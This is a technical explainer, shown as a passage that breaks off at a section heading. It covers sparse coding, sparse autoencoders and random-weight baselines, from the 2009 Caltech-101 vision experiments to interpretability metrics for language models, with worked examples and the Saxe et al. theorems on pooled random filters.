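# Random and simple baselines for learned features, from 2009 vision networks to sparse autoencoders

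## Sparse features and the baselines they are tested against

In machine learning, a feature is a quantity that a program computes from raw data and that later steps use in place of the data. Examples are how closely a patch of a photograph resembles a vertical edge and whether a sentence is in French. For decades engineers designed features by hand. A learned feature comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until they fit a body of examples. Training takes computing time and doesn't always improve the results. To check whether it has, researchers can replace the learned feature with a baseline, a substitute that takes little computation, such as random numbers or a very simple method, and measure again.

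Sparse features are features of which only a few are active for any one input. Researchers have compared them with random baselines twice, first in computer vision and later in language models. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) found in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* that filters made of random numbers could perform nearly as well as learned ones. The later comparison tested sparse autoencoders, small networks used to break a language model's internal activity into readable parts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoders can earn similar scores on trained language models and on ones with random weights.

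### Sparse coding

Sparse coding is the older of the two techniques. It represents an input, such as the 81 brightness values of a nine-by-nine image patch, as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a larger set, called the dictionary. Signal processing had long used dictionaries that mathematicians worked out in advance. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) credit Olshausen and Field's 1996 work in neuroscience with learning the dictionary from data. Vectors learned from patches of natural photographs tend to look like short edges at various positions and angles.

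Write x for the input and D for the dictionary, a matrix with one vector per column. Sparse coding looks for the list of coefficients s that minimises

||x − Ds||² + λ||s||₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction Ds. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a positive number λ that sets the price of using them. (Counting the non-zero coefficients would be the more literal measure of sparsity, but minimising a count means searching through combinations of columns, which is hopeless for a large dictionary. The sum of absolute values is tractable and still drives most coefficients to exactly zero.)

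Sparse coding learns the dictionary D by alternating between two steps. It solves for the coefficients of many inputs with D fixed, then improves D with the coefficients fixed. *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* (Lee, Battle and colleagues, 2006) also caps the length of each column of D. Without the cap, the algorithm could lengthen every column and shrink every coefficient to match, which would move the penalty towards zero without making the coefficients any sparser.

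An example with two-number inputs shows the trade-off. Let x = (3, 4), let λ = 1, and let the dictionary hold three vectors of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first plus four times the second rebuilds x exactly, with a penalty of 7. Five times the third also does so, with a penalty of 5. The sum of squared error and penalty is lowest at 4.5 times the third, which gives a reconstruction of (2.7, 3.6), a squared error of 0.25 and a total of 4.75. The penalty therefore favors the single vector that fits, but it also shrinks the coefficient below the value that fits best, which is a known problem with the method.

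### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding is slow because it runs a separate minimisation for each new input. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, added a trained predictor that estimates the coefficients in one pass, and a penalty on the difference between the predicted and actual coefficients. If the weight on that penalty grows without limit, the coefficients must equal the prediction, and the system becomes close to a sparse autoencoder.

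A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce its own input while few hidden units are active. Each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder turns the input into latent values z, and the decoder turns those back into a reconstruction x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are weight matrices and the b's are vectors of offsets. The columns of W_dec are the SAE's dictionary, with one direction per latent. In the basic version, training minimises ||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁, averaged over many inputs. This is the sparse coding objective with the encoder's output z in place of s.

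SAE designs differ mostly in the function f, which helps to enforce sparsity. ReLU sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no λ. BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

In a simple example, the decoder is the dictionary above, the encoder's rows are the same three vectors, the offsets are zero, and f is TopK with k = 1. For x = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder multiplies it by (0.6, 0.8) to return (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction from one latent. ReLU would keep all three values, and the output would be (6, 8), twice the input, because the three directions overlap and the decoder counts the same parts of the input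 more than once. A trained ReLU encoder has to avoid this through its weights and offsets.

Given the input x = (4, 3), the same SAE's encoder computes 4, 3 and 4.8. TopK keeps only the 4.8, so the reconstruction is (2.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 1.96. If the input was made from four units of the first direction and three of the second, the reconstruction is fairly close even though the only active latent represents a third direction that wasn't used to make the input.

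Real SAEs are much larger. Some of those in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) have about 131,000 latents, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time.

### Why researchers wanted sparse features

Around 2009 the goal was to classify images with few labels. Hand-designed features took expert knowledge and a lot of labour, as Lee (2010) observed in a doctoral thesis, and they carried over poorly to new kinds of data. Learning features from labelled images alone was difficult because labels were scarce. In a talk that summer, *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun (2009) gave the example of Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 object categories with about 30 training images each. Unlabelled photographs were plentiful, so researchers could learn a dictionary from unlabelled patches, apply the resulting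 features across whole images, and save the labels for training a simple classifier. Sparse features looked especially suitable because spreading inputs over many dimensions, with only a few active at once, tends to make categories easier to separate with a flat boundary.

In language models, the goal is to interpret the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Many of these numbers, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things instead of each standing for one thing, as one might hope. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

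The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as storing more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions of which few are active at once. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If a network assigns features to nearly perpendicular directions, each active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of many others. This interference does little harm as long as most features are absent most of the time. In the paper's smallest example, a network with two dimensions and five features stores only the two most important when all five are usually present, but stores all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each is absent 90% of the time.

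In this picture, an activation vector is a sparse sum of feature directions, which is the form an SAE produces. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, proposed SAEs as a way to separate these directions using only unlabelled activations. They connect the work to an ambitious safety goal of listing all of a model's features, which would let people rule out dangerous behaviour such as deception. However, the loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. The method assumes that optimising for these will also find the directions the model uses, and the (4, 3) example shows how that assumption can fail.

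### The measures

Classification accuracy is the share of held-out test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. The baseline from random guessing depends on the task, and is about 1% with 101 equally common categories and 50% with two.

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

1 − (average of ||x − x̂||²) / (average of ||x − mean of x||²)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the mean. For the single input (4, 3), if the mean is zero, it is 1 − 1.96/25, or about 0.92. A reconstruction can therefore score high even when it is based on a wrong account of where the input came from.

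An auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts where the latent is active. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, one language model reads 40 short passages on which the latent is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description. Another model then applies the description to passages that may or may not activate the latent, in one of two tasks:

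- In *detection*, the scoring model decides for each whole passage whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
- In *fuzzing*, each passage comes with certain tokens marked, and the scoring model decides whether the marks fall on tokens where the latent is active.

A description that gets the words right but the context wrong can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Papers often report either score as an AUROC, the probability that the scoring model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores shift with choices like which passages the pipeline happens to draw, so comparing them between papers is risky. Comparing a trained system with its baseline inside one pipeline is much safer.

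A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a label. For a yes-or-no label, it learns one weight per activation, adds up the weighted activations and predicts yes if the sum is above a cut-off. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because a probe measures a layer without changing the network. High accuracy means that the information is present in an easily usable form, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

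Sparse probing restricts the probe to a few units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) allowed at most k neurons, sometimes only one, to find the neurons most closely tied to a property such as the language of a text. SAE researchers apply the same test to latents. If a single latent accurately predicts whether a text is French, the SAE has concentrated that concept in one latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes two versions of the test in SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests. The earlier version uses 5 datasets of labelled text, and the later one uses 113.

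### Three kinds of baseline

Suppose an SAE trained on a language model gets an average detection score of 0.90, where chance is 0.50. To test whether this score depends on what the language model learned, the team replaces every weight in the model with a random number, then trains and scores a new SAE on the randomized model's activations. If the new SAE scores 0.88, then 0.38 of the original SAE's 0.40 margin over chance can be obtained without the language model having learned anything. If it scores 0.55 instead, the original 0.90 is good evidence that the score depends on learning.

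A result like 0.88 is plausible because a random network still produces similar activations each time the word "Tuesday" appears. An SAE can give that pattern its own latent, and the description "the word Tuesday" will then predict almost perfectly when that latent activates.

This comparison is a random-network baseline, which runs the same analysis on a network with random weights to test whether a result depends on what the network learned. If the two networks score the same, the score can't be used as proof that the trained network has meaningful latents that the random one lacks, though it may still have them. For example, one latent might track irony, which a random network wouldn't be expected to represent, and score no higher than a latent that tracks the word "Tuesday".

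A random-dictionary baseline leaves the language model unchanged but fixes some of the feature extractor's weights at random values or keeps them near those values. One version freezes the decoder's directions and trains only the rest. The baseline tests whether a result depends on what the extractor learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that if a measure reflects learned directions, an SAE that was free to learn them should do clearly better than the baseline. The baseline is only partly random, since everything outside the frozen part still trains and may compensate.

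In the vision systems, the bank of filters was the learned extractor, so randomizing the filters tested the whole extractor at once. An SAE is applied to a language model that was trained separately, so a result can depend on the training of one and not the other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats random SAE parts and random language models as checks on different sources of apparent interpretability.

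A simple-method baseline need not be random. It applies a simpler method to the same task to test whether the task needs the extractor at all. For images, the simpler method might be K-means, which sorts inputs into K groups and represents each group by its average. For language models, it might be a linear probe, or a prompt that asks the model for the desired behaviour. The comparison needs to be fair, and Lamsiyah and colleagues want the competing methods to have matched information. A linear probe for French requires someone to have thought of French and labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE's latents exist before anyone has chosen a concept. If the probe wins, nobody needs an SAE to detect French, but the SAE might still find a concept that nobody had thought to label.

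## Random filters on Caltech-101, 2009

Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over every part of an image, did badly on Caltech-101 when they learned everything from its labels. LeCun reported a recognition rate of 29.0% for one such network, against 64.6% for a system that used SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edges. The usual explanation was that 30 labelled images per category were too few to train so many weights. Jarrett and colleagues measured how much it helped to learn the filters from unlabelled patches instead. They also varied the fixed operations that follow the filters. Random filters matched learned ones only when followed by the right operations.

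### One stage of the network

The team converted each photograph to grayscale, shrank it and evened out its contrast, which left 143 × 143 pixels. One stage of feature extraction then has five steps:

1. Each of 64 filters is a 9 × 9 grid of weights. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the 81 pixels under the filter by its weights and adds up the products. The responses of one filter across all positions form a feature map.
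2. A tanh function squashes each response into the range from −1 to 1, and a gain (one number per filter) rescales it.
3. The network takes the absolute value, which discards the sign.
4. Local contrast normalisation rescales each value relative to the values around it.
5. Average pooling replaces each 10 × 10 window of a feature map with its mean. The windows start five positions apart, so each map shrinks to 26 × 26.

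The absolute value keeps positive and negative responses from cancelling when they are averaged later. For example, a bright bar on a dark background might give a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. If a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, the responses, leaving out the tanh, are 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. Their average is 0, the same as for a blank row, so pooling erases the bar. With absolute values, the average is 0.4.

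Normalisation first subtracts from each value a weighted average of its surroundings, taken over a 9 × 9 neighbourhood and all the feature maps, with nearby positions counting most. It then divides the result, v, by a measure of local spread:

y = v / max(c, σ)

Here σ is the square root of the weighted average of v² over the same neighbourhood, and c is the mean of σ across the image. Dividing by σ brings faint and strong edges to a similar scale, and the floor c stops the network from amplifying noise in flat regions. Because the neighbourhood spans all the maps, a filter's normalised output also depends on how strongly the other filters respond at the same spot.

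A one-stage system passes its 64 pooled maps straight to a multinomial logistic regression classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each category and turns the sums into probabilities. A two-stage system first repeats the five steps on the pooled maps. Its second stage has 256 feature maps, each combining 16 randomly chosen maps from the first stage, and passes 4,096 numbers to the classifier.

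### Four ways to set the filters

Jarrett and colleagues labelled their training protocols with letters:

- **R**: the filters are random and stay fixed. Only the classifier learns from labels.
- **U**: a sparse method learns the filters from unlabelled patches, and they then stay fixed. Again only the classifier learns from labels.
- **R+**: the filters start out random, and training on labels then adjusts the filters and the classifier together.
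- **U+**: the filters start from the sparse method's solution, and training on labels then adjusts everything.

A doubled letter, such as RR or U+U+, means two stages.

The sparse method was Predictive Sparse Decomposition (PSD), the version of sparse coding with a trained predictor that Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had published the year before. For a patch x, a dictionary D and coefficients s, it minimises

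||x − Ds||² + λ||s||₁ + α||s − F(x)||²

The prediction in the third term is F(x) = g tanh(Wx + b), where g holds one gain per coefficient. The experiments used α = 1. For each training patch, the algorithm uses F(x) as a first guess at s, then adjusts s by gradient descent to minimize the whole sum. With s fixed, it takes one small step to improve D's reconstruction and one to improve F's prediction, and rescales the columns of D to length one.

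The network uses only F at recognition time. The U filters are the rows of W reshaped into 9 × 9 grids, and the tanh and gain are the second step of the stage.

In SAE terms, F is the encoder and D is the decoder, but PSD reconstructs the input from coefficients that may differ from the encoder's output. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also tried an autoencoder version, in which the coefficients must equal the encoder's output. It learned good features when the number of features was close to the number of input dimensions, but PSD did better with much larger dictionaries. PSD also differs from an SAE in that F doesn't output exact zeros, so the classifier received features that were only approximately sparse.

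PSD did well in tests in 2008. Its encoder ran more than 100 times faster than an exact sparse coding solver and gave better recognition on Caltech-101. The better recognition was probably due to stability, since PSD's coefficients changed sign or dropped to zero less often between consecutive video frames than the exact solver's did. On handwritten digits, PSD had the worst reconstruction error of the methods compared but the best classification accuracy, an early sign that reconstruction error is a poor measure of how useful features are. A one-stage system with PSD features reached 53% on Caltech-101. These tests compared PSD only with raw pixels or other trained features, not with random filters.

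### The results

The table gives recognition rates in percent, averaged over categories and over five random draws of the training set. Most of the rates have an error of at most one point. Every system begins with filters and tanh, and the rows differ in the steps that follow.

| Steps after the tanh | R | U | R+ | U+ | RR | UU | R+R+ | U+U+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, normalisation, average pooling | 53.3 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
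| Absolute value, average pooling | 31.7 | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| Normalisation, max pooling | 32.1 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Normalisation, average pooling | 15.3 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 31.0 | 34.0 |
| Average pooling only | 12.1 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 29.7 | 32.0 |

With all five steps in place, random filters score 1.1 points higher than sparse-learned ones with one stage and 0.8 points lower with two. Given the error bars, these differences are too small to favor either method. Training the random filters on labels adds 1.5 points with one stage and 1.8 with two. Going from one stage of untrained random filters to two adds 9.6 points.

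Jarrett and colleagues also tried Gabor filters, hand-designed patterns of parallel stripes that fade towards the edges and resemble the filters that sparse methods learn. These reached 52.3% with one stage, again about the same as random filters, and only 55.8% with two. They called the Gabor results considerably worse than random, but that is true only of the two-stage version. Its second stage used templates copied from the first stage's outputs, which probably explains the low score better than the Gabor filters do.

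Even an R system uses labels to train its whole classifier, which has about 4.4 million weights in the one-stage version (43,264 inputs for each of 102 categories, including one for backgrounds). The 64 filters have only 5,184 weights. The comparison therefore tests whether learning those 5,184 weights helps when the system already has a large trained classifier.

To see what the random filters were responding to, Jarrett and colleagues searched for the input image that most strongly activated each pooled unit. For both learned and random filters, this image was a grating, or parallel stripes at a particular angle, though the gratings for random filters were fainter and noisier. A filter that looks like static can still respond more to some orientations than others once the later steps have processed its output. Saxe, Koh and colleagues explained this effect mathematically in *On Random Weights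 and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011).

### When learning the filters did help

The tie between random and learned filters disappears without contrast normalisation. Random filters fall to 31.7% accuracy in one stage and 33.7% in two, and sparse learning adds 11.6 and 13.0 points respectively. The team also tested max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window instead of the average. In the two-stage system with max pooling and no absolute value, sparse learning adds more, 18.4 points.

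In *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010) summarised the two-stage results and called unsupervised pre-training crucial when the new operations are missing. The bottom row of the table doesn't fit that claim, because with average pooling alone, sparse learning raises the two-stage system's accuracy only from 8.8% to 9.1%. If averaging has cancelled most of the signal, better filters can't recover it. So sparse learning helped most in mediocre architectures and hardly at all in the best and worst ones.

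Training on labels compensated better for a bad architecture. It raised the bottom row's two-stage random system from 8.8% to 29.7%, close to the 29.0% that LeCun had quoted for the earlier convolutional network. With the absolute value and normalisation added, the same kind of training reached 64.7% without unlabelled data. This better network had just as many weights, so the old diagnosis of too many weights was mostly wrong. The course slides *Neural networks* use these results to teach that architecture can matter more than the learning algorithm, especially with little training data.

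### A weak test, and a test with more labels

Caltech-101 makes it hard to tell good features from mediocre ones. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested a deliberately crude model on the dataset. The model used fixed Gabor filters, normalisation and a linear classifier, and had no explicit way of handling changes in an object's position, size or pose. It got 67% with 30 training images per category, above every figure in the table, while raw pixels got 17.3%. The researchers then gave the model what should have been an easier task, telling computer-rendered cars from planes. As they gradually increased the variation in position, size and pose, its accuracy fell to chance (50%).

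Their explanation was that people had composed the Caltech-101 photographs, so objects sit in predictable places and backgrounds often reveal the category. A near-tie on such a dataset is weak evidence that random filters can do the hard part of recognition.

Jarrett and colleagues had their own doubts about Caltech-101, mainly about its size, and ran a second experiment on NORB. NORB contains photographs of toys in five categories, taken systematically from many angles and under different lighting. It has 4,860 training images per category, and the test images show different toys. The team trained two-stage networks on subsets of 20 to 4,860 images per category.

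With few labels, random filters had about the same error rate as filters trained on labels. As the number of labels grew, the trained network's error kept falling, to 5.6% on the full set, while the random network's error stayed high. In the random network, more labels can improve only the classifier. The fixed operations also mattered less with more labels. A trained network without the absolute value or normalisation still reached an error of 6.9%.

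This experiment shows that filters trained on plenty of labels beat random ones. It compared only RR and R+R+, with no UU network, so it doesn't show whether *sparse-learned* filters would also have beaten random ones. The networks were also much smaller than on Caltech-101, with 8 and 24 feature maps in the two stages instead of 64 and 256. Eight random filters may miss some useful orientations, so a larger random network might have done better.

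### Searching for architectures

If architecture matters this much, one option is to search many architectures for a good one. Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) did this in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach*. They generated 7,500 three-layer networks, randomly choosing the number and size of filters, the type of normalisation and dozens of other settings. Each network learned its filters from unlabelled video, such as clips from the television series *Law and Order*, and was then tested on telling rendered cars from planes. The work took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles.

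Scores ranged from chance to above 80%, and about one network in 500 was clearly better than the rest. The team tested the best five on new objects and faces, where they generally outperformed five established vision systems. The five kept most of their advantage when the team retrained them from different random starting filters or on different clips, so the gain came largely from the architecture. The filters in this search were learned, though, and the paper includes no comparison with random ones. Saxe and colleagues report that James DiCarlo, one of the paper's authors, told them random weights had done slightly worse than learned ones.

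Pinto and Cox (2011) dropped filter learning from their next search to save time. *Beyond Simple Features* describes 5,915 two-layer and 6,917 three-layer networks with fixed random filters, tested on whether they could tell if two photographs showed the same person. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of news pictures. The three-layer networks again ranged from chance (50%) to above 80%. Because every filter was random, this spread must come almost entirely from the architecture. On a separate test set with different people, the best single network scored 84.1%. A weighted combination of the best networks and a simpler Gabor model scored 88.1%, above the previous record of 86.8%.

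So random filters could be part of a record-setting system. But the search picked the top five of thousands of networks by their scores on labelled faces, which is a form of learning even though it never changes a filter weight. Pinto and Cox didn't repeat the search with learned filters, and they listed as an open question whether learning would add anything.

### Sparsity without pre-training

The New York group returned to the value of sparse learning in a paper that it wrote in November 2011 and posted only in 2016, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* This time Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) separated sparsity from pre-training. They started from random filters and trained the whole network on labels, but added a penalty on the size of its outputs:

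classification loss + λ||z||₁

Here z is the output of a stage after pooling. The L1 penalty makes the features sparse, as in sparse coding, but the method uses no dictionary, reconstruction or separate training phase on unlabelled patches.

On Caltech-101, again with 30 images per category, training on labels with the sparsity penalty reached 69.0%. The same two-stage network reached 65.4% when trained on labels without the penalty, and 66.2% with PSD pre-training followed by training on labels. Pre-training therefore added 0.8 points, which is within the error, and the penalty added 3.6. Sparsity did help, and the penalty was a more effective way to get it than PSD pre-training, with less computation.

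The best pre-trained system reached 70.6%. It had a more elaborate encoder, in which features suppress one another, and was pre-trained with category labels as well as patches. The same system reached 67.8% when pre-trained without the labels. Jarrett and colleagues concluded that a gain of 1.6 points might not justify the extra phase.

Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories with thousands of labelled images each, were more favourable to pre-training. Random filters reached only 47.5%, against 70.5% for the same network trained on labels, a gap that fits the NORB result. With the simple encoder, training on labels gave 70.0%, the L1 penalty raised that to 73.1%, and unlabelled pre-training raised it to 74.7%. For the last figure, the team learned the first-stage filters on larger patches, sliding each filter across the patch as the network does. PSD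 treats every small patch separately and tends to learn the same edge several times in slightly shifted positions. The sliding version avoids those copies, which leaves room for more varied filters.

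## Why untrained convolutional networks can classify images

Jarrett and colleagues found by numerical search that pooled units respond most to gratings even when their filters are random. Saxe and colleagues proved this for a simpler kind of unit, in which convolution and pooling produce the preference for gratings regardless of the filter. They then measured how well whole networks with untrained filters classify images.

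### The square-pooling unit

A square-pooling unit looks at one n × n window of an image, x, through one k × k filter, f. It computes its output in three steps:

1. Convolve. Slide the filter over the window and take its response at every position where it fits. This gives (n − k + 1)² responses.
2. Square each response.
3. Add up the squares.

The unit computes p(x) = Σ (f ∗ x)², where ∗ is convolution and the sum runs over all positions. A 6 × 6 filter f in a 20 × 20 window x gives 225 responses, which the unit squares and adds into one number. Squaring replaces the absolute value used in the Caltech-101 networks. The unit has no tanh or contrast normalisation.

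The input that makes p largest has to be found among inputs of the same length, with squared pixel values that add up to 1, because doubling the contrast of any input quadruples the output. At a single position, a filter that looks like static responds most to an input that also looks like static, but the pooled unit responds most to a different kind of input.

### The best input is a grating

The proof needs one simplification. Ordinary convolution stops at the edges of the window, whereas circular convolution lets the filter wrap round to the opposite side, so that there is a response for every pixel. For a circular unit, Theorem 2.1 gives the best unit-length input exactly:

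x[m, s] = (√2 / n) cos(2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ)

Here m and s are the row and column of a pixel. The filter, once padded with zeros to n × n, is strongest at vertical frequency v and horizontal frequency h, both counted in cycles per window. The phase φ, which sets where the light and dark stripes fall, can take any value. The theorem assumes that v and h aren't both zero. If they are, as with a filter whose weights are all positive, the best input is a uniform patch.

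The proof rests on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an input as a sum of waves. Write z(v) for the amount of wave v in x, and F(v) for the amount of it in the filter. Circular convolution never mixes waves. If wave v goes in, the same wave comes out, multiplied by F(v). The transform can also be scaled so that it preserves length, which turns the sum of squared responses into

p(x) = Σ |F(v)|² |z(v)|²

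For a unit-length input, the |z(v)|² add up to 1, so p is a weighted average of the filter's squared spectrum. It is largest when all the weight is on the spectrum's largest value. Since pixels are real numbers, the weight must be split equally between that frequency and its mirror image, which together make one cosine. The cosine can have any phase because |z(v)|² doesn't depend on phase.

A one-dimensional window of four pixels is small enough to check by hand. For the filter (2, 1, −1, 0), F at frequency 0 is the sum of the weights, 2, and its square is 4. At frequency 1, F is 3 − i, with a squared size of 10. At frequency 2, it is 2 − 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. Frequency 3 is the mirror image of frequency 1 and also gives 10. The theorem predicts a maximum of 10, reached by any wave that completes one cycle in the window.

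| Unit-length input | Responses at the four positions | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −1, −3, 1)/√2 | 10 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, the same wave shifted by one pixel | (1, 3, −1, −3)/√2 | 10 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, the same wave shifted by half a pixel | (2, 1, −2, −1) | 10 |
| (2, 1, −1, 0)/√6, the filter's own pattern | (6, 1, −4, 1)/√6 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, constant | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
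| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, alternating | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The filter's own pattern produces the largest single response in the table, 6/√6 or about 2.45, but a smaller total than the wave.

Saxe and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a square-pooling unit with a random filter is both frequency selective and translation invariant. It responds most to one frequency, and moving the grating doesn't change its output. Engineers had long built both properties into recognition systems, often with Gabor filters.

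The formula for p also suggests why learning the filters might add little, which the theorem alone doesn't explain. In the four-pixel example, the output for any filter is a weighted sum of the same three quantities, the input's energy at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. Three random filters will almost always have spectra different enough for a linear classifier to recover all three energies, so a learned filter can't add information, though it may make a useful combination easier to find. The same algebra works for ordinary convolution, but the number of random filters that guarantees full recovery grows quickly with filter size, from 136 for 4 × 4 filters to 32,896 for 16 × 16 ones. Real networks have far fewer than 32,896 filters, so learning may still help.

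### Ordinary convolution

Real networks don't wrap their filters round the edges. Theorem 2.2 covers the ordinary case, at the price of an error term. For some sinusoid x_sin and every unit-length input x,

p(x_sin) ≥ p(x) − 4k³||f||²/n

A circular unit computes every response of the ordinary unit plus some extra ones at the edges, so the ordinary unit's output never exceeds the circular unit's. Given the circular unit's best sinusoid, the ordinary unit misses only these edge responses, of which there are fewer than 2kn. No pixel of the sinusoid is larger than √2/n, and each response involves k² pixels, so each squared edge response is at most 2k²||f||²/n². Multiplying this bound by 2kn gives the error term, which shrinks towards zero as the window grows.

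This bound is loose at realistic sizes. No unit-length input can drive the unit above k²||f||², so the theorem guarantees nothing unless n is more than 4k. The paper's example of 6 × 6 filters in 20 × 20 windows doesn't meet this condition, since n is 20 and 4k is 24. Neither do the networks in its experiments that move their filters one pixel at a time. Numerical results are better evidence at these sizes. For six random filters, the computed best inputs for ordinary convolution were gratings much like those for circular convolution, differing mainly near the border.

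### Taking the convolution out

If frequency selectivity and translation invariance explain the accuracy of random networks, removing them should lower that accuracy. Saxe and colleagues tested this by giving some networks a different random filter at each position, with everything else the same. Each pooling unit in these networks sums squared responses from unrelated filters, so the theorems no longer apply.

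They chose 11 architectures at random from 24 combinations of filter size (4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels across), pooling size (3, 5 or 9) and stride, the distance the filter moves between positions (1 or 2). They used simplified versions of two standard image sets. NORB-mono keeps only the left picture of each NORB stereo pair, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and CIFAR-10-mono is CIFAR-10 in greyscale. They trained a linear classifier on the pooled outputs. To average out the effect of chance, they drew ten sets of random weights for each version of each architecture on NORB-mono and five on CIFAR-10-mono, for a total of 330 networks.

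Removing convolution lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points on NORB-mono and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10-mono. Both drops are larger than their error margins (0.29 and 0.93), so the test supports the theory, but they are small compared with the gain from using random networks instead of raw pixels. The same classifier on raw pixels got 72.6% on NORB-mono and 28.2% on CIFAR-10-mono. The best convolutional random network reached 53.2% on CIFAR-10-mono, 25 points more than raw pixels, and convolution can account for only a small part of that gain.

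In a 2010 version of the paper, Saxe and colleagues reported that some architectures did equally well on CIFAR-10-mono with and without convolution. Preliminary experiments suggested other causes, such as each filter covering only a small area of the image and the nonlinear step that follows it. Random weights drawn from uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian distributions did equally well as long as they were centred on zero. This condition is consistent with the theorem, since weights with a positive average would make many units respond most to uniform brightness.

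### Random against trained weights

The team then trained the same 11 architectures. They first used topographic independent component analysis (TICA), which learns filters from unlabelled images by making the pooled outputs sparse, and then adjusted the filters using labels. Training improved every architecture. On CIFAR-10-mono, the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy, against 53.2% for the best random one. The random network therefore achieves about four fifths of the trained network's gain over raw pixels.

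Many trained networks still lost to random networks of a different design. The 2010 version gives an example from each dataset:

| Dataset | Random network | Accuracy | Trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORB-mono | 8 × 8 filters, stride 1, 5 × 5 pooling | 89.6% | 8 × 8 filters, stride 2, 3 × 3 pooling | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10-mono | 4 × 4 filters, stride 1, 3 × 3 pooling | 53.2% | 16 × 16 filters, stride 1, 3 × 3 pooling | 50.9% |

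In both rows, the better-performing network also applies each filter at many more positions, 625 against 169 on NORB-mono and 841 against 289 on CIFAR-10-mono. Denser sampling of the image may therefore explain some of what looks like better design.

These experiments are a weaker test of sparse learning than the Caltech-101 ones. They compare random filters only with filters that were both pre-trained on unlabelled data and trained on labels, so they don't show how much TICA contributed by itself. The team also stopped training on labels early, after 80 steps, to save time, so the trained networks might have done somewhat better with more steps.

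On the full NORB dataset, a one-layer square-pooling network with 48 random filters scored 95.2% with no feature learning. Its closest trained counterpart, a TICA system, scored 96.1%, and the trained convolutional network of Jarrett and colleagues had scored 94.4%. K-means features did better than all three, at 97.2%. The random network had 48 feature maps and the TICA system had 16, because random filters carry less risk of overfitting. The comparison therefore isn't like for like, but it does resolve the doubt about the earlier NORB experiment, which used eight random filters, by showing that with more filters and a different architecture, random weights could perform comparably to trained ones on NORB even with all the labels.

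Saxe and colleagues concluded that researchers should report the accuracy of their architecture with random weights alongside the trained result. Readers who see only a trained accuracy of 96.1% may credit all of it to the learning algorithm. If they also see that random weights reach 95.2%, they can tell that most of the accuracy comes from the architecture. The comparison also helps researchers avoid underrating a good algorithm that was tested in a poor architecture.

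### Searching with random weights

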